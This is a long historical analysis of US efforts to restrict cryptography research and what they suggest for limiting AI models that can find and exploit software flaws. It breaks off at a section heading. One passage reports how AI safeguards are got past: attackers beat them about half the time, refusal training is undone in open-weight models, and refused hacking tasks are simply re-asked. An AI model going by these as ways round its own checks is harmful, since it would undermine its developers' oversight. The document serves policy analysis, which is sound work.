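# Restrictions on cryptography research and their lessons for limiting access to dangerous AI capabilities

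## What was restricted, by what means, and how to judge the results

Cryptography is the practice of writing messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Until the mid-1970s, governments did almost all the serious work on it, in secret. When university researchers and computer companies entered the field, the United States government tried to slow the spread of their results with secrecy orders on patent applications, voluntary review of papers before publication, and export licences. The effort lasted until about 2000. Governments and AI companies have since adopted similar methods for AI models that can find and exploit flaws in software, and in June 2026 the US government went as far as issuing an export order.

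Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and warned against simply copying the way governments handled encryption. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that disclosure customs differ so much between fields that nobody should assume one field's customs will suit AI.

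### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into gibberish and back again. The National Research Council's *A Brief Primer on Cryptography* (1996) describes a simple cipher that numbers the letters of the alphabet and adds 1 to each, so that CAB becomes DBC. Here the algorithm is addition, and the key is the number added. If two correspondents suspect that someone has learned their key, they can switch to adding 7 without changing the algorithm. Cryptographers assume that an opponent will eventually learn the algorithm, so they judge a cipher by how well it protects messages when only the key is secret.

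An eavesdropper who knows the algorithm can try every key until a meaningful message appears. This is called brute-force search, and against the adding cipher it takes a few dozen attempts at most. Modern ciphers make it impractical by using very long keys, which add very little computation for the legitimate user. Computers store keys as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A machine that tests a million keys a second would take 13 days to try all the 40-bit keys and about 2,300 years to try all the 56-bit keys.

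A cipher can be easier to break than this arithmetic suggests, because a weakness in the algorithm may let an eavesdropper skip most of the keys and because computers keep getting cheaper. The National Research Council estimated that a cipher that cost $1 billion to break in 1945 cost about $10 to break in 1996. The council nevertheless thought that a key of perhaps 168 bits could make brute-force attacks permanently infeasible.

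The adding cipher is a secret-key system, meaning that the sender and the receiver use the same key. Its weak point is that the two parties must share the key before they can write to each other in secret. If every pair in a group of 1,000 people needs its own key, the group needs 499,500 keys. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption, in which each person has two mathematically related keys. Anyone can use a person's public key to encrypt a message to them, and that person decrypts it with a private key that they keep secret.

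The best-known version is RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a year later. It works even with small numbers, though not securely. For example, Bob picks two prime numbers, 17 and 29, and multiplies them to get 493. He publishes 493 and a second number, 3. To send him the number 10, Alice calculates 10³ = 1,000, divides by 493 and sends the remainder, 14. Bob raises 14 to the power of his private number, 299, and divides by 493. The remainder is 10, Alice's message.

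Bob found 299 by calculating (17 − 1) × (29 − 1) = 448 and looking for a number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 448 (3 × 299 = 897 = 2 × 448 + 1). An eavesdropper who could split 493 into 17 and 29 could calculate 299 the same way. Splitting 493 takes seconds, but real users choose primes of a hundred digits or more. In the 1970s no one knew how to split the product of two such primes in a reasonable time, though no one had proved that it couldn't be done quickly. Bob can also use RSA in reverse, applying his private key to a document. Anyone can check the result with his public key, so it works as a signature.

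### The National Security Agency and its fears

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers the communications of foreign governments and protects the secret communications of the United States. Its near-monopoly on cryptology had several causes. Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history declassified in 2007, pointed to the resources required, which only governments could muster. There was also no civilian market. Kahn (1979), in *Cryptology Goes Public*, observed that businesses sometimes used codes but almost never broke those of their competitors, and that for a long time the only cryptologists outside the NSA were a few hundred hobbyists who solved puzzles with pencil and paper. Official secrecy was another cause. For nearly 30 years after the war, the Allies hid the fact that they had read Germany's wartime ciphers.

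Computers ended this. Thieves no longer had to get to a filing cabinet, because they could copy electronic records from a remote terminal anywhere. Banks and civilian agencies began to want encryption, and academics began to study it. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the US Commerce Department, found more than two dozen firms selling cryptographic equipment and dozens of scientific papers from the previous five years.

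*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the government's three main fears about this open research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA would struggle to break. They might also learn from published work that their existing ciphers were weak. And publications might reveal something about American codes.

Of these, the fear that foreign traffic would become unreadable concerned the agency's central work. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said in a January 1979 speech that the NSA would hardly still be in the signals intelligence business if it did not sometimes break a code.

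One codebreaking group inside the NSA wanted to take no action against academic cryptography because, as Johnson reports its reasoning, any public discussion might prompt other nations, especially in the Third World, to buy better encryption devices. Kahn thought the agency overrated this danger. Japan kept its main diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the Americans had broken it. In 1960 two NSA employees defected to Moscow and named countries whose codes the agency could read, and several of those countries changed nothing. Kahn granted that more cautious governments do change their systems on suspicion alone.

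Papers that gave clues to American codes were a worry because the equipment stays in service for so long. Wallerstein wrote that some machines still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. A paper that was harmless when it appeared might therefore do damage twenty years later.

The NSA's missions also conflicted, because a cipher that protects an American bank will protect a foreign ministry just as well. When the agency debated whether to help with the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for civilian use, Johnson found that some of its staff used an argument from the 1940s that securing one's own messages matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's.

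### Three legal methods

A secrecy order withholds a patent and forbids the applicant to disclose the invention. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent commissioner can issue one if a defence agency considers disclosure harmful to national security. In the 1970s, an inventor who disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Walling and colleagues report more than 250 secrecy orders on cryptography before 1978. The method has an obvious gap because it covers only people who apply for patents. In one disputed case, the NSA's director remarked that there would have been no question of an order if the inventor had simply published in an academic journal.

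Under the prepublication review that American cryptographers came to know in the early 1980s, an author sent a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay. Authors did not have to take part, and those who did could ignore the NSA's requests. The agency therefore depended on their goodwill and on seeing a paper before copies had circulated among other researchers. In AI, the counterpart is a developer giving a government body a new model to examine before release.

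Export controls mainly restrict products. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 and its regulations, cryptographic devices were on the US Munitions List along with guns, ammunition and warships, and an exporter needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the Defense Department. But the regulations also covered "technical data", meaning unclassified information useful for designing or making a listed item, and they treated disclosing it to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which lawyers now call a deemed export. Kahn pointed out that, read literally, the rules made it illegal to publish a paper or give a conference talk on cryptography without government approval. No court seemed to have tested the rules.

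### AI models that find and exploit software flaws

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. Customers send requests over the internet to servers that the company controls, where the model runs, and receive only its answers. Other developers, including the leading Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

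Safeguards are the measures that developers take to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. They train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious accounts, which they can then close. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers who had ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses most of these tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that filters, monitoring and bans all require control over access, and that people who have the weights can often easily undo the training to refuse. When one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked again.

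A software flaw is a vulnerability when an outsider can use it to make a program do something its owner never intended. For example, a program might reserve space for a name of 100 characters but never check the length of what a visitor types. A longer entry spills into neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one, called an exploit, can take control of the machine. Testers measure the ability to build exploits separately from the ability to find flaws. ExploitBench, a benchmark that appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a vulnerability it is given. Defenders want both skills too, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and needs fixing. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities and to develop fixes, and security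 teams have to apply for access to it.

Breaking into an organisation usually takes many such steps in a row. AISI tests this ability on simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into that network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published its own assessment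 under the headline *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Four questions

Judging any of these restrictions, on ciphers or AI models, requires asking how much time it gained, what got out and how, what harm it did to defenders or trust, and what would probably have happened without it.

The usual measure of time is lead time, the interval between a discovery made or held in secret and its independent rediscovery or release elsewhere. Lead time gave the NSA more years of readable foreign messages, and it gives people who defend computer networks a chance to repair software before attackers get equally good tools. On AISI's tests, the leading open-weight models of the first half of 2026 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A later estimate from the research group Epoch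 AI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is in the same range. Restrictions don't explain all of that gap, much of which may only reflect that some companies are better than others at building models.

Leaks take different forms depending on what the government is trying to restrict. Vermeer argues that non-physical things are far harder to govern than physical ones, and an algorithm fits on a few sheets of paper. But some makers of cipher machines told Kahn that they got round the licence rules by delivering the machines to a foreign embassy in Washington, which sent them home in the diplomatic bag. Sometimes just the news that something is possible gives away enough, so codebreakers hide their successes as well as their techniques.

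The harm from restrictions is easier to study than the benefit. Walling and colleagues expected restrictions to discourage researchers, hand business to foreign competitors and leave civilian systems open to fraud, and they noted that secrecy about parts of the Data Encryption Standard had fed suspicion that the NSA could break it. They also recognised an argument for restriction, which was that drug dealers and illegal bookmakers could use good encryption against police wiretaps. But their study was unclassified and covered the effects on American society, leaving out the threat to intelligence work, on which the case for restriction mainly rested. Most public evidence about cryptography has the same bias, because the losses to business and research are on record and the NSA's successes stayed secret.

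Any judgement of the restrictions depends on an estimate of what would have happened without them, and a different estimate can change the verdict. By 1979, Kahn wrote, cheap electronics had already put excellent cipher machines within reach of more countries, and codebreakers were getting less as a result. So the NSA would have lost some of its sources even if American professors had published nothing. Export licences raise the same question. If a buyer can get an equally good machine in another country, refusing the licence loses the American seller an order without protecting anything. Walling and colleagues therefore wanted to require licences only for leading-edge equipment that was significantly better than what foreign firms already sold.

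## Discoveries that agencies and IBM kept secret, 1970–1997

Secrecy is most likely to work when the discoverers themselves agree to stay silent, as happened twice in the 1970s. Mathematicians at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart of the NSA, found public-key encryption before Diffie and Hellman, and designers at IBM found a powerful way to attack ciphers. Outsiders later made the same discoveries and published them, so we can work out how long each secret lasted.

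### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

In the 1960s the British armed forces were giving cipher equipment to ever smaller units, and each device needed secret keys that someone had to deliver by hand, guard and destroy. Clifford Cocks, later GCHQ's chief mathematician, recalled in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that the rising cost of this work led his colleague James Ellis to look for an alternative.

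Like everyone else, Ellis had assumed that two people could not write to each other in secret unless they already shared a secret. He wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* (1987) that a wartime report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. It described a telephone line on which the person receiving the call adds loud noise. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the receiver knows what he added and can subtract it. The caller needs no key, because the receiver takes part in the encryption. One night in bed, Ellis asked himself whether ordinary ciphers could work this way, and within a few minutes he had proved that they could.

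Ellis set out the proof in a secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. He imagined three enormous look-up tables, which even an eavesdropper could have. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result and the message in the second table and sends back the entry. The recipient looks up this entry and the original random number in the third table to get the message. Since the entries in the first two tables are in random order, an eavesdropper can only search through them. For a message of 100 bits, or about 20 letters, that means up to 2¹⁰⁰ entries. No one could build such tables, and Ellis claimed only that a secure system was possible in principle.

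GCHQ then spent almost four years looking for a practical version. Cocks joined in 1973, after giving up a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he said that his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about the problem one afternoon, when he had been in the job for about six weeks. Cocks didn't realise how many people had already failed to solve it. He saw that he needed a calculation that was easy to do and hard to undo, thought of multiplying prime numbers, and had the basis of a method overnight.

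Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, described a version of what is now called RSA in which the sender raises the message to a power equal to the product of the primes. RSA uses a separate public number for that power. With the primes 17 and 29 again, the recipient publishes only their product, 493. To send the number 10, the sender raises 10 to the power 493, divides by 493 and sends the remainder, 334.

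To decrypt it, the recipient needs two private numbers. The first, multiplied by 17, must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 28 (29 − 1). The second, multiplied by 29, must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 16 (17 − 1). Both are 5 here, since 17 × 5 = 3 × 28 + 1 and 29 × 5 = 9 × 16 + 1. The recipient raises 334 to the fifth power and divides the result separately by 29 and by 17. The remainder is 10 both times, so the message is 10, the only number below 493 that leaves those remainders. Cocks estimated that an eavesdropper would need roughly as many steps as the fourth root of the public number to factor it, or about 10⁵⁰ steps for a 200-digit number.

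Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend of Cocks, proposed a different approach in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). The sender locks the message by raising it to a secret power and passes it to the recipient, who adds a second lock in the same way, using their own secret power. The message then goes back to the sender, who removes the first lock and returns it to the recipient, who removes the second.

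He later simplified this into a way for two people to agree on a key. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 2 and 19. Alice secretly picks 5, divides 2⁵ by 19 and sends Bob the remainder, 13. Bob secretly picks 8, divides 2⁸ by 19 and sends back the remainder, 9. Alice then raises 9 to the fifth power, Bob raises 13 to the eighth, and both divide by 19 and get a remainder of 16, which they can use as their key. An eavesdropper sees 13 and 9, but no one knows an efficient way to work out the secret numbers from the remainders when the numbers are very large.

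Williamson did not write the method down until August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*. He delayed partly because he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption" (Williamson, 1976). He could not prove that the method was secure, though he conceded that no one could prove that ordinary ciphers were secure either.

### Rediscovery at Stanford and MIT

Diffie had a different motive. He thought that cryptography should free people from trusting anyone except those they were writing to, but users of the systems of the time had to trust a central office that gave out the keys. UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000), which reprints two New York Times articles by Peter Wayner, describes how he travelled around the United States looking for people who would discuss the subject. In September 1974 he made a half-hour appointment with Hellman, and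 they talked until nearly midnight. Some of Hellman's colleagues considered cryptography "born classified", like the design of the atomic bomb.

Another student, Ralph Merkle, was already working on how strangers could communicate securely. Diffie at first persuaded a friend of Merkle's that it couldn't be done, but then returned to the problem himself. He and Hellman presented the general idea at a conference in New York in June 1976. In November they published a method of agreeing on a key that differed only slightly in its mathematics from Williamson's. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described RSA in an MIT memo dated 4 April 1977. They published it in a journal in February 1978, despite a warning that such publications might break export rules. Cocks learned of their work from *Scientific American*.

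GCHQ had taken 46 months to get from the idea to a workable method, while the outsiders took about ten. Cocks solved the problem overnight, so its difficulty can't explain all of the difference. Ellis admitted that his number theory was weak, and in a closed organisation the problem took years to reach someone with the right training. Any mathematician could work on the problem once Diffie and Hellman had published it.

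### How the British work became public

GCHQ kept its own work secret for another two decades. According to *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, by the science writer Simon Singh in The Sunday Telegraph, it was about to go public in 1987 but grew cautious again when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*. GCHQ itself said only that there had been no urgency, in an explanation that Gutmann (1997) copied to a mailing list in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*. In December 1997 Cocks was due to speak about public-key encryption at a conference in Cirencester and expected awkward questions, so GCHQ released Ellis's history, about a month after Ellis's death.

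Some historians were uneasy about the evidence. Campbell reported in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* (1999) that GCHQ had posted retyped papers and would not provide the originals, so no one could check the dates or wording. GCHQ later released two of Ellis's original reports, as Baker noted in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto* (2016). The original of the 1970 proof closely matches the retyped version. Diffie accepted the British claim.

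The NSA has a weaker claim to have discovered public-key methods. Admiral Inman said in the early 1980s that his agency had done so in the early 1970s, but Campbell found nothing to confirm it. GCHQ had shared Cocks's idea with its allies, so Inman may have been describing British work. The NSA now credits the discovery to the three Britons and admitted them to its Hall of Honor in 2021. However, NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* (2021) attributes Cocks's method to Ellis.

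### The Data Encryption Standard and its 56-bit key

In 1973 and 1974, the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that could protect the government's unclassified computer data. It chose one from IBM and, in January 1977, published it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys.

Critics thought the key was too short. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) describes an August 1976 workshop where experts tried to estimate how much time and money it would take to try every key. The bureau said its existing machines would need 17,000 years. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try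 all the keys. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. That machine would have to test about 830 billion keys a second, roughly six million times as many as the bureau's computers. Purpose-built machines did break 56-bit keys in the late 1990s.

The critics also suspected that the NSA had weakened DES so that it could read messages encrypted with it. The committee found that the agency had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. According to Johnson's internal history, the NSA wanted a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one, and 56 bits was a compromise. But the committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, and most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

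A classified lecture that the NSA wrote for its own staff is better evidence against a hidden weakness. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, Boak (1981) told newcomers that the agency still knew no way to break DES except by trying all the keys, and that its director had approved DES for some classified messages. Approving it would have been reckless if the agency knew of a secret flaw. Boak added that if he knew whether the NSA could break DES, he wouldn't tell them, since either answer would help foreign governments judge their own ciphers.

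### The attack that IBM kept quiet

Critics were also suspicious because IBM would not explain how it had chosen the numbers in DES's S-boxes, the eight small tables the cipher relies on. At a second workshop, in September 1977, IBM said that the NSA had asked it not to discuss some of the test findings. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the IBM team knew of a technique now called differential cryptanalysis and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it.

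DES encrypts each block in 16 rounds. In every round it combines half of the block with part of the key, passes the result through the S-boxes, shuffles the output and combines it with the other half. DES combines two strings of bits by writing 1 in each position where they differ and 0 where they match. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that simple equations can't describe, so without them the cipher would be trivial to break.

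The attacker must get the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that he has chosen to differ in known positions. Suppose one message contains 1011 and the other 0010, which differ in the first and last bits. If DES combines them with the key bits 0110, they become 1101 and 0100, which still differ in the first and last bits. Any other key bits would also preserve the difference, so the attacker can follow it through this step without knowing the key.

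The S-boxes change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. For example, 32 pairs of inputs to the first S-box differ only in their first, second and fourth bits. These pairs produce just 8 of the 16 possible output differences. One of those differences occurs for 8 of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses it will be right a quarter of the time.

He makes a prediction like this for every S-box that the difference reaches in each round, and the chance that all of them are right is the product of their separate chances. Most pairs of messages don't follow the predictions. When a pair comes out of the machine with the difference he predicted, he assumes that every prediction was right and works out which key bits fit. With enough pairs, he can find the whole key.

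IBM chose its S-boxes to make an attacker's predictions of output differences as unreliable as possible. Among the 32 pairs of inputs with a given input difference, it allowed no output difference to occur more than 8 times. It also required that changing one input bit always change at least two output bits, which spreads the difference to more S-boxes and forces the attacker to make more predictions. The attacker's best remaining method uses three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. The chance of success in each of those rounds is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234.

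Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the technique, found that they could skip the bets in some of the first and last rounds, leaving twelve rounds and six sets of bets. 234 to the sixth power is about 160 trillion, their estimate of how many messages the attack needs. That is far fewer than the number of keys, but the target's machine would have to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text supplied by the attacker. Coppersmith considered the attack infeasible.

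Differential cryptanalysis was much more effective against many other ciphers than against DES, so after talking to the NSA, IBM decided not to explain DES's design. Coppersmith wrote that an explanation would have revealed the technique and reduced the American lead in cryptography. Walter Tuchman, another designer, recalled that the NSA had them stamp their documents confidential, in a passage quoted in the online encyclopedia entry *Data Encryption Standard*. The team numbered each document and locked it in a safe.

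The S-boxes themselves were public, and by late 1976 a group that included Diffie, Hellman and Merkle had worked out several of IBM's design rules from them, but the group did not find the attack. The breakthrough came from work on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a short version of FEAL using some of the ideas behind the attack. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

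### How long each secret lasted

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by others | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 (memo), February 1978 (journal) | 3 years 4 months to the memo, about 4 years to the journal |
| Diffie-Hellman key agreement | Williamson, related method January 1974, same method August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Usually given as 2 years, but only 3 months on paper |
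| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

Williamson's lead is uncertain because he wrote up the final method two months after Diffie and Hellman presented their general idea in New York. Ellis said that Williamson had thought of the method much earlier, but no published document gives a date. The table also measures only the lead over researchers who published. Soviet cryptographers may have known some or all of this, and Boak said that the NSA had never seen an unclassified Soviet document about their work.

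Commercial demand probably helps explain why the attack stayed secret much longer than the encryption methods. Anyone who wanted to link computers securely needed a way to share keys, and Diffie and Merkle had both started working on the problem by the mid-1970s. A bank has little use for a new way to break ciphers, and Boak noted that American companies were not usually interested in publishing such research.

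Differential cryptanalysis seems to have stayed secret more because few people were looking for it than because it was hard to find. Den Boer, Murphy, and Biham and Shamir arrived at all or part of the technique within about two years once a few academics started attacking ciphers like FEAL, which would be unlikely if the idea were very hard to find. DES may also have helped keep the technique secret, because it was the obvious cipher to study and IBM had built it to resist this attack.

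Luck also affected the lead times. If someone had shown Ellis's problem to a number theorist in 1970, GCHQ might have been seven years ahead on RSA. The table covers only four discoveries, three of them from one office, so it can't establish a typical lead time.

### What the secrecy cost

GCHQ got little from its discovery. Cocks said that GCHQ seriously considered using his method but decided, correctly at the time, that it would be too expensive. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key, though special hardware could have been much faster. Foreign governments would have faced similar costs, so hiding the idea from them in the early 1970s probably protected few intelligence sources.

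Secrecy also made it harder to improve the idea. Williamson wrote that he needed help from someone who knew more number theory, and that he lacked the background to follow new research on computational complexity. Campbell pointed out that an academic in Williamson's position could have asked experts anywhere in the world. None of the notes by Cocks and Williamson mentions digital signatures, which became one of the main uses of public-key encryption. As late as 1981 Boak doubted that the technique was "a wave of the future", partly because anyone could send a message while pretending to be someone else. Digital signatures solved much of that problem, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had put them in the title of their 1977 memo.

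Even one of the leading American designers of equipment for checking arms control treaties first heard of public-key cryptography from *Scientific American*, he told Campbell. He started work immediately, and by 1986 RSA was running in monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Diffie recalled that Ellis told him when they met, "You did much more with this than we did."

IBM's silence had a more direct benefit, since it kept a powerful attack from foreign codebreakers who had not found it themselves. How much intelligence the NSA gained from this is still secret. But suspicion of a hidden weakness lingered because the government could not explain why the S-boxes were strong. In June 1992 the NSA answered questions from a Houston Chronicle reporter, who published the reply in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992). When asked whether it had weakened DES, the agency still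 relied on the Senate committee's finding from 14 years earlier, although Biham and Shamir had already published the attack.

The secrecy also kept outsiders from checking IBM's design rules. By the time Coppersmith published his account, Mitsuru Matsui had found a different attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which needed somewhat less text and did not require the attacker to choose the messages. The attack was still impractical, but Coppersmith acknowledged that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have protected better against it. As far as he could remember, the team had not used one.

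## Secrecy orders and pressure on researchers, 1975–1987

GCHQ and IBM could keep their discoveries secret because their staff agreed to stay silent, but university researchers had made no such promise. Between 1975 and 1987, these researchers faced secrecy orders on their patent applications, a warning that they might be breaking export law, and NSA objections to their research grants.

### How a secrecy order works

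A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for other people to make it, which is a problem if the invention has military uses. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) includes an example that a Navy lawyer gave Congress in 1950. He said that someone given a barrel of the Navy's new hull paint couldn't work out how to make it in a reasonable time, but a patent application for the paint would tell them how.

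Only a few dozen people at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) work on secrecy, according to a former commissioner's court declaration described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). They look for applications in fields that the defence agencies have listed as sensitive and send them to the agencies. In 1986 the office received about 125,000 applications, referred about 6,000 and issued about 150 secrecy orders. One of its lawyers gave these figures to the Associated Press, whose story was copied to an online discussion group in *Closing the Barn Door, American Style* (Outerbridge, 1987). *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (Landau, 1988) gives a higher figure of about 350 new orders a year.

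If the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue an order. It can point out that the invention is already public, but it can't refuse. In practice, agency heads had delegated the decision to people well below them. The House committee complained that the "detrimental" test was looser than the one for government documents, which could be classified only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage. The agencies' opinions could also change over time. The Navy later developed another hull paint, which kept barnacles off for up to five years, and advertised it to commercial buyers without a secrecy order.

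Secrecy orders vary in severity. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes one type that mainly prevents illegal exports and leaves the inventor fairly free to use the technology. A second type requires the inventor to treat the application as a classified document, and a general order covers the remaining cases. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent rights and face a fine or prison, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*.

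An order lasts for one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Until March 1979, agencies did not have to renew orders. The national emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950, during the Korean War, lasted almost 28 years, and the Invention Secrecy Act kept every order in force until six months after it ended.

An inventor can petition the Patent Office to change or lift an order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. The Act also allows an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The House committee found that, by 1980, no court had reviewed whether an order was justified or whether the Act violated the constitutional right to free speech.

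Inventors can also claim compensation, though few have. The committee heard of only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, a period in which the military's patent board had requested tens of thousands of orders. The department had denied ten of the claims and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. The agencies argued that an inventor had lost nothing if the government was the only possible buyer and didn't use the invention. In a later case, two inventors sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

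At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures that Aftergood collected in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office had imposed 356 new orders in the previous twelve months, up from 125 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, gives a more recent total of 6,543.

### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers on cryptography and was about to hold a symposium with more of them. He warned that the IEEE and its authors might be prosecuted under the arms-export rules for "exporting" technical articles.

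Meyer gave only his home address in his letter, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Corrigan-Gibbs reports in *Keeping Secrets* that Meyer wrote the letter on Admiral Inman's first day as director. Inman denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

Hellman had already asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff wouldn't tell him. After seeing the letter, he asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. Schwartz thought he could. The rules on classified information and atomic energy did not cover unclassified work on cryptography. That left the arms-export rules, and it was unclear whether a prosecution under them would survive a free-speech challenge. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him in court but could not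 go to jail for him.

Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their work at the symposium. Schwartz advised against it, because they weren't university employees and a long court case would damage a student's career more than a professor's. They wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977, at Cornell University, they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers.

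The government did nothing. The letter had frightened two students out of speaking that afternoon, but it kept none of their results secret and brought the dispute into *Science* and the New York Times. Interest in the subject was already hard to contain, since *Scientific American* had described RSA that August and about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the full report.

### Orders on George Davida and three Seattle engineers

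The first secrecy orders to cause a public dispute over cryptography came in 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device to protect computers from intruders. A foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. Six months later, Davida received a letter forbidding him to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents.

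Wallerstein notes that the letter gave no reason for the order, no duration and no information about whether he could appeal. Landau reports that the NSA had requested the order. The university's chancellor protested to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that had paid for the research, and local and national newspapers covered the story. The Patent Office withdrew the order in June 1978, about two months after issuing it. The official explanation was a "bureaucratic snafu".

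The secrecy order on Davida's device may also have been unlawful. Under the House committee's reading of the Act, if a government agency owns a share in an invention, only that agency can ask for a secrecy order. The committee criticised the Patent Office for circulating patent applications for such inventions to the defence agencies, and used the NSF as its example. On that reading, if the NSF owned a share in Davida's device, the NSA had no right to request the order.

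Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, which stopped their plan to sell a low-priced voice scrambler, a device that makes telephone or radio conversations unintelligible to eavesdroppers. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978 after more protests and press coverage. The engineers had more to lose than Davida because their small business couldn't sell its product while they waited, whereas an academic can turn to other research.

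The NSA later conceded internally that it had sometimes gone too far. Boak told new staff in 1981 that people who wanted information classified were capable of claiming irreparable harm when there was little or none. His example was the agency's "past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices".

### The dispute over research grants

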